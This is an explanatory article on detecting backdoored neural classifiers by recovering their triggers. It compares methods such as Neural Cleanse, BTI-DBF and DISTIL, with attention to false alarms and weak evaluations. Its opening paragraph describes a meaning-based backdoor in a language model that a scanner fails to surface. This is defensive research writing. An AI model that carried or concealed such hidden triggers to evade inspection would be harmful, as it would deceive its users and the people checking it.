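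A trigger based on meaning is harder to leak, because it has no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so the full scanner, with its 510 settings, might have found more. But the scanner searches for recurring strings, so it would still be poorly suited to a trigger that an attacker can word in many ways.

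## Does a recovered pattern prove that there is a backdoor?

A recovered pattern doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Suppose an inspector finds a pattern that makes a classifier label most digits as 8s. She can check that it works by adding it to clean images that the search didn't use, but classifiers without a backdoor also have such patterns. Even if someone did plant a backdoor, the pattern may look nothing like the attacker's white square, and only someone who has the original trigger can compare the two.

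Papers on trigger recovery often move from one of these claims to another. *UNICORN* (2023), which introduced a recovery method, treats a model as backdoored if some recovered pattern can control its predictions. Some published success rates measure how often a method tells backdoored classifiers from clean ones, while others measure how often it identifies the right target class in classifiers already known to be backdoored.

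### Patterns that work on clean classifiers

A very simple classifier shows how a universal adversarial perturbation can fool a model that has no backdoor. Suppose the classifier chooses between 3 and 8 by multiplying each of 784 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and lowering the rest by 0.1 adds

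784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92

to the total in favour of 8. The pattern adds the same amount to every image, as long as no pixel reaches its limit of brightness, so it changes the label of every image on which 3 was ahead by less than 3.92. A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, so the effect varies between images, but one pattern can still fool it on most of them.

Searching for a universal perturbation is almost the same as searching for a trigger. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) say that a search for universal perturbations could replace the first step of their own trigger search. They also note that universal perturbations tend to be scattered across the whole image, while a typical trigger is a compact patch.

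A recovered pattern's appearance is weak evidence for or against a backdoor. Some attackers use faint triggers that cover the whole image, and a search that penalises size can confine an ordinary perturbation to a few pixels. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 attack that used universal adversarial perturbations as its triggers. An inspector who recovered one of these couldn't tell from the pattern alone whether anyone had planted it.

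Clean training data can also create something close to a trigger. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every photograph of a face dataset. The classifier may learn to recognise the glasses, and may then label anyone who wears them as that person. The paper calls this a natural backdoor, and although it is a security problem, it isn't evidence of tampering.

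An inspector needs something to compare a recovered pattern with before treating it as evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares the patterns recovered for each class of one classifier and looks for one that is abnormally small. Alternatively, the inspector can run the same search on classifiers known to be clean and see how often it raises a false alarm.

### A test on clean face classifiers

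Raj and colleagues made the second kind of comparison. They looked for triggers that a person could wear, such as sunglasses or a hat. Their method doesn't train a generator. For each person the classifier can recognise, it works as follows:

1. It uses gradient descent to find a pattern *v* that minimises E[−log *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + *v*)] + λ<sub>1</sub>TV(*v*) + λ<sub>2</sub>‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, where *f*<sub>*t*</sub> is the confidence in person *t*.
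2. It takes 50 pictures of accessories and finds the position and size at which each one best matches *v*.
3. It pastes each accessory onto clean faces at that position and measures the attack success rate.

TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Sixteen bright pixels in a solid square share 16 edges with dark pixels, while sixteen isolated ones share 64, so this term favours solid shapes over speckles. The last term keeps the pattern small. The method flags the classifier if the best accessory for any person has a success rate above a chosen threshold.

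One test of the search for accessories used 50 backdoored classifiers, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The inspector's pictures were similar to the attacker's accessories but not the same. For 92% of the classifiers, the method found an accessory that worked more than 80% of the time. The attacker's type and colour of accessory were among the five best candidates for only 74%. In at least nine of the 50 classifiers, the method found a working trigger but didn't identify the planted one. The gap was wider in ten classifiers whose trigger combined two accessories, where the figures were 80% and 20%.

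Raj and colleagues then ran the full test on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers, and averaged the results over ten repeats. The ROC-AUC was 0.817, which means the backdoored classifier would score higher than the clean one in about 82 of the 100 possible pairs. With the threshold at 80%, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored classifiers and 50% of the clean ones.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common backdoors are. If half of the classifiers that an inspector receives are backdoored, 65% of the alarms at this threshold are correct. If one in 100 is backdoored, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. A pass is more informative than an alarm: when half of the classifiers are backdoored, only about 11% of those that pass have a backdoor.

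Raj and colleagues interpret the false positives as "inadvertent backdoors", although they still count them as errors. This interpretation is partly reasonable, because a picture of a real accessory did make the classifier label most faces as one person. But the method also gives a clean classifier many chances to fail, because 1,283 people and 50 accessories make 64,150 combinations to choose from. If each combination independently had a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, the method would still flag 47% of clean classifiers.

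### Separating ordinary features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues tried to make the recovered pattern more specific to the backdoor. Their method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the internal features that the classifier needs for clean images. It then trains a generator to preserve those features and change the others.

Write *h*(*x*) for the features that the classifier's convolutional layers compute from an image *x*, and *c* for the layers that turn them into a label. The method learns a mask *m*, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, by minimising

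E[loss(*c*(*m* · *h*(*x*)), *y*) − loss(*c*((1 − *m*) · *h*(*x*)), *y*)]

where *y* is the correct label. The first term is low when the features that the mask keeps are enough to classify clean images. The minus sign rewards the mask for leaving behind features that classify them badly. After 20 rounds of updates, the mask stays fixed.

The generator *G* takes a clean image and outputs a marked version of it. It trains for 30 rounds to minimise

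‖*m* · (*h*(*x*) − *h*(*G*(*x*)))‖ − ‖(1 − *m*) · (*h*(*x*) − *h*(*G*(*x*)))‖

while keeping *G*(*x*) within a set distance of *x*. Suppose a clean 3 has the features (4, 3, 0), where the first two describe strokes and the last responds to the trigger, and the mask is (1, 1, 0). A marked image with features (4, 3, 5) has a loss of −5. An image that erases part of the 3 and has features (1, 3, 0) has a loss of 3. The generator therefore learns to add the trigger feature instead of damaging the digit.

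Neither formula includes a target class. The inspector finds the class afterwards by giving the marked images to the classifier and noting the most common label. One generator is enough for all classes, and training it took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time the fastest competing method took.

BTI-DBF was tested on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 100 classes from ImageNet. The table shows how often several methods identified the right target class on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each figure covers ten backdoored classifiers, with five searches on each.

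| Attack and trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF without the mask | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, small square | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended, faint noise over the image | 100% | 96% | 42% | 100% |
| Label-consistent, small square | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 16% | 86% | 24% | 100% |
| IAD, pattern that varies with the image | 18% | 18% | 22% | 100% |
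| BppAttack, coarser colours | 16% | 34% | 44% | 98% |

Learning the mask made a large difference. But every classifier in this test had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often BTI-DBF would raise a false alarm on a clean one. The method always returns some generator, even for a clean classifier, because clean classifiers also have features they rely on less.

Xu, Huang and colleagues also used the classifier's own features to measure how far the recovered marked images were from the attacker's. This distance was a poor guide to whether a method had identified the right class. It was 0.09 both for Neural Cleanse on IAD, where the method identified the right class 18% of the time, and for BTI-DBF on the label-consistent attack, where the method was right every time.

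The repair procedure trains the classifier to label the generator's images correctly, then trains the generator again on the repaired classifier, and repeats both steps for five rounds. After repair, the BadNets trigger still worked 21.5% of the time without the repetition, compared with 1.4% when the steps were repeated. Repetition makes the procedure more like a GAN, because each network trains against the latest version of the other. Cycling is therefore possible in principle, although five rounds would give it little time to develop.

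### What happened when others tested it

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a different group, tested whether BTI-DBF could tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with 20 classifiers per attack, it flagged 19 of those backdoored with IAD and all 20 with BppAttack, but only seven with WaNet, five with BadNets and none with Blended. It raised no false alarms on 20 clean classifiers.

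They trace the failures to the formula for the mask. Nothing in it stops every entry of *m* from becoming 1. When that happens, the remaining features are all zero, so the final layer has no information about the image and can only guess. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.30 (log 10), which the formula rewards as if the mask had isolated something harmful. In a BadNets classifier, the mask's entries summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17.

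Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised detections to 18 for BadNets, 20 for Blended and 18 for WaNet. This is good evidence that the mask was a large part of the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. The mask for an IAD classifier was nearly as full, at 7,895, and the original method detected that attack well.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also compared the corrected version with other methods on three network designs. The next table adds up their results, so each entry is out of 60 classifiers. BAN, their own method, makes small harmful changes to the classifier's parameters and checks whether the errors concentrate on one class.

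| Classifiers flagged | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | Corrected BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

UNICORN can search for more kinds of trigger than Neural Cleanse. It detected more of the advanced attacks, but it also flagged a third of the clean classifiers. A more flexible search has more ways to find a pattern that works on a clean classifier, which may explain the false alarms. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean classifiers, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

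The IAD row also shows that a search for a fixed pattern can completely miss a trigger that varies with the input. A generator that takes the image as its input can vary its pattern to match such a trigger, but the inspector can then no longer look for similar patterns across different images, which is the clue GangSweep relies on.

Reported repair results differ even more. After repair with BTI-DBF, the Blended trigger worked 7.9% of the time in tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, but 100% of the time in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets pattern on CIFAR-10 but for Blended produced a pattern very different from the planted one. Both papers that criticise BTI-DBF propose rival defences, and details such as the blended image may have differed between the tests. Still, two groups had trouble with the same attack, so the original results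 for Blended probably don't hold in general.

### Steering a diffusion model towards a trigger

A pixel search may return an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a trigger. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) address this problem by searching with a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on about 64 million images. They expected the model to avoid the scattered noise that fools clean classifiers, because it tends to produce structured pictures.

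For a source class *s* and a suspected target class *t*, the method works as follows:

1. It starts from an image of pure random noise.
2. At each of 50 steps, the diffusion model removes some of the noise. The method also moves the image in the direction that most increases log(*f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*)), which makes the suspect classifier favour *t* over *s*.
3. It adds a little random noise at each step, to disrupt patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right.
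4. It accepts the final image δ as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to *t* with high confidence, such as 0.95. Otherwise it starts again, up to five times.
5. It adds δ to images of class *s* that the search didn't use, and calculates the average of *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + δ) − *f*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x* + δ).

If the marked images get an average confidence of 0.9 for the target and 0.05 for the source, the score is 0.85. The classifier's overall score is the highest over all pairs of classes, and DISTIL flags the classifier if that score exceeds a threshold.

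Only the search is data-free, although Mirzaei and colleagues use that term for the whole method. The score in the last step requires real images of the source class. These images make the test stronger because a pattern has to work on pictures that were not used to create it.

Testing every pair is slow because 43 traffic signs make 1,806 pairs. A faster version tests each target class with only the source class that the classifier represents most differently, which leaves 43 pairs. This lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points in the paper's own results, although the paper says it doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

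### How well did DISTIL work?

Mirzaei and colleagues tested detection methods on two public collections of backdoored classifiers. One of them, BackdoorBench, covers 11 attacks on each of three datasets. It had only one clean classifier for each network design, so they added 100 more. On BackdoorBench, DISTIL distinguished backdoored classifiers from clean ones with an average accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 81.3% for BTI-DBF and 58.8% for Neural Cleanse.

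TrojAI, the other collection, has several rounds of increasing difficulty. The table compares DISTIL with three earlier methods and with a version of DISTIL that adjusts the pixels directly instead of using a diffusion model. K-Arm searches over pixels and gives more computing time to the classes that look more promising.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | K-Arm | DISTIL without diffusion | DISTIL |
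|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 84.6 |
| 11 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 80.4 |

The paper's main table lists these figures as accuracy, but an appendix lists the same figures for DISTIL as ROC-AUC, so it isn't clear which they are. DISTIL averages 81.5 and K-Arm 80.1. K-Arm did better in three of the six rounds, and DISTIL's small lead depends on round 11.

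DISTIL also benefited from knowledge that many inspectors lack, because Mirzaei and colleagues chose its settings using TrojAI's training models. With fixed settings, its results fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points. In another TrojAI round, with networks that locate objects in photographs, DISTIL scored 63.7% and the best rival 54.3%, so even DISTIL was wrong more than a third of the time.

Identifying the target class was harder than detecting a backdoor. On traffic signs, DISTIL's average detection accuracy was about 89%, but it identified the right target class in only about 73% of the backdoored classifiers. Some of its correct detections therefore probably came from a pattern for a class that was not the target. Anyone who used such a pattern to repair the classifier could leave the backdoor in place.

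This test is also another independent evaluation of BTI-DBF. Xu, Huang and colleagues had reported that the method identified the right target for every WaNet classifier trained on traffic signs. Mirzaei and colleagues found that it did so for 65% of such classifiers.

### Does it help to prefer natural images?

A diffusion model trained on photographs will probably do badly at this task. Like a generator trained on clean digits, it tends to produce images that resemble its training data, and few photographs look like a white square. Steering a diffusion model towards a class is also a standard way to generate members of that class, so if the target is "cat", the search could produce a picture of a cat instead of the trigger.

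In the TrojAI tests, searching with the diffusion model gave better overall results than the same search over pixels, by 8.6 points in round 0 and 23 points in round 11. The choice of diffusion model also mattered. One trained on a narrower collection of images did 3.3 to 8.7 points worse than the default, but the two also differed in design, so the training images may not explain the whole gap.

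But the pixel search in that comparison was weak. It scored 74.5 in round 0, while K-Arm scored 91.3 without any preference for natural images. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, the TrojAI rounds mostly use patch-shaped triggers, which are the kind of pattern K-Arm searches for. When the trigger is a small patch, favoring small patterns may well be more useful than favoring natural ones.

Detection doesn't require the recovered pattern to look like the trigger. WaNet bends the image slightly, which no fixed picture added to every image can reproduce. DISTIL still reached 84.4% on WaNet with CIFAR-10, presumably by finding another pattern to which the backdoored classifiers were unusually sensitive. Mirzaei and colleagues show examples in which the recovered pattern resembles the planted one, as well as shapeless patterns from clean classifiers. These examples are encouraging, but much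 weaker evidence than the detection rates.

Resemblance matters more when a person has to work out what the trigger is. To test this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four were patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were real objects that happened to be in a photograph, such as a fork. They used each of seven existing tools to produce 100 images per trigger, kept the best ten, and measured how well those images helped people identify the trigger.

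The tools included TABOR, which extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties, and several methods that generate images that most strongly activate a chosen part of the network. The best method overall adjusts an image generator's internal values until its output works as an adversarial patch. Casper had helped develop this method in earlier work, so the comparison wasn't fully independent. Casper and colleagues then made a version that trains the generator itself, which can quickly produce many different patches.

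This result supports using a generator trained on natural images when the trigger is a recognisable object. It provides little evidence about triggers such as white squares or faint noise, because Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would recognise. They also told each tool which class to target in a classifier they knew was backdoored, so the experiment didn't test for false alarms.

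They warn that even a recognisable pattern can mislead, because a recovered patch may look like a fork to a person while the classifier responds to some hidden texture in it. One of their new tools searches for natural images to paste into other images, so an inspector can test the effect of a real object. Raj and colleagues did much the same with pictures of sunglasses and hats. If pasting in a picture of a real fork changes the label, the inspector can be more confident that the classifier responds to forks. She still can't conclude that someone tampered with the classifier, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier also learns to associate forks with food.
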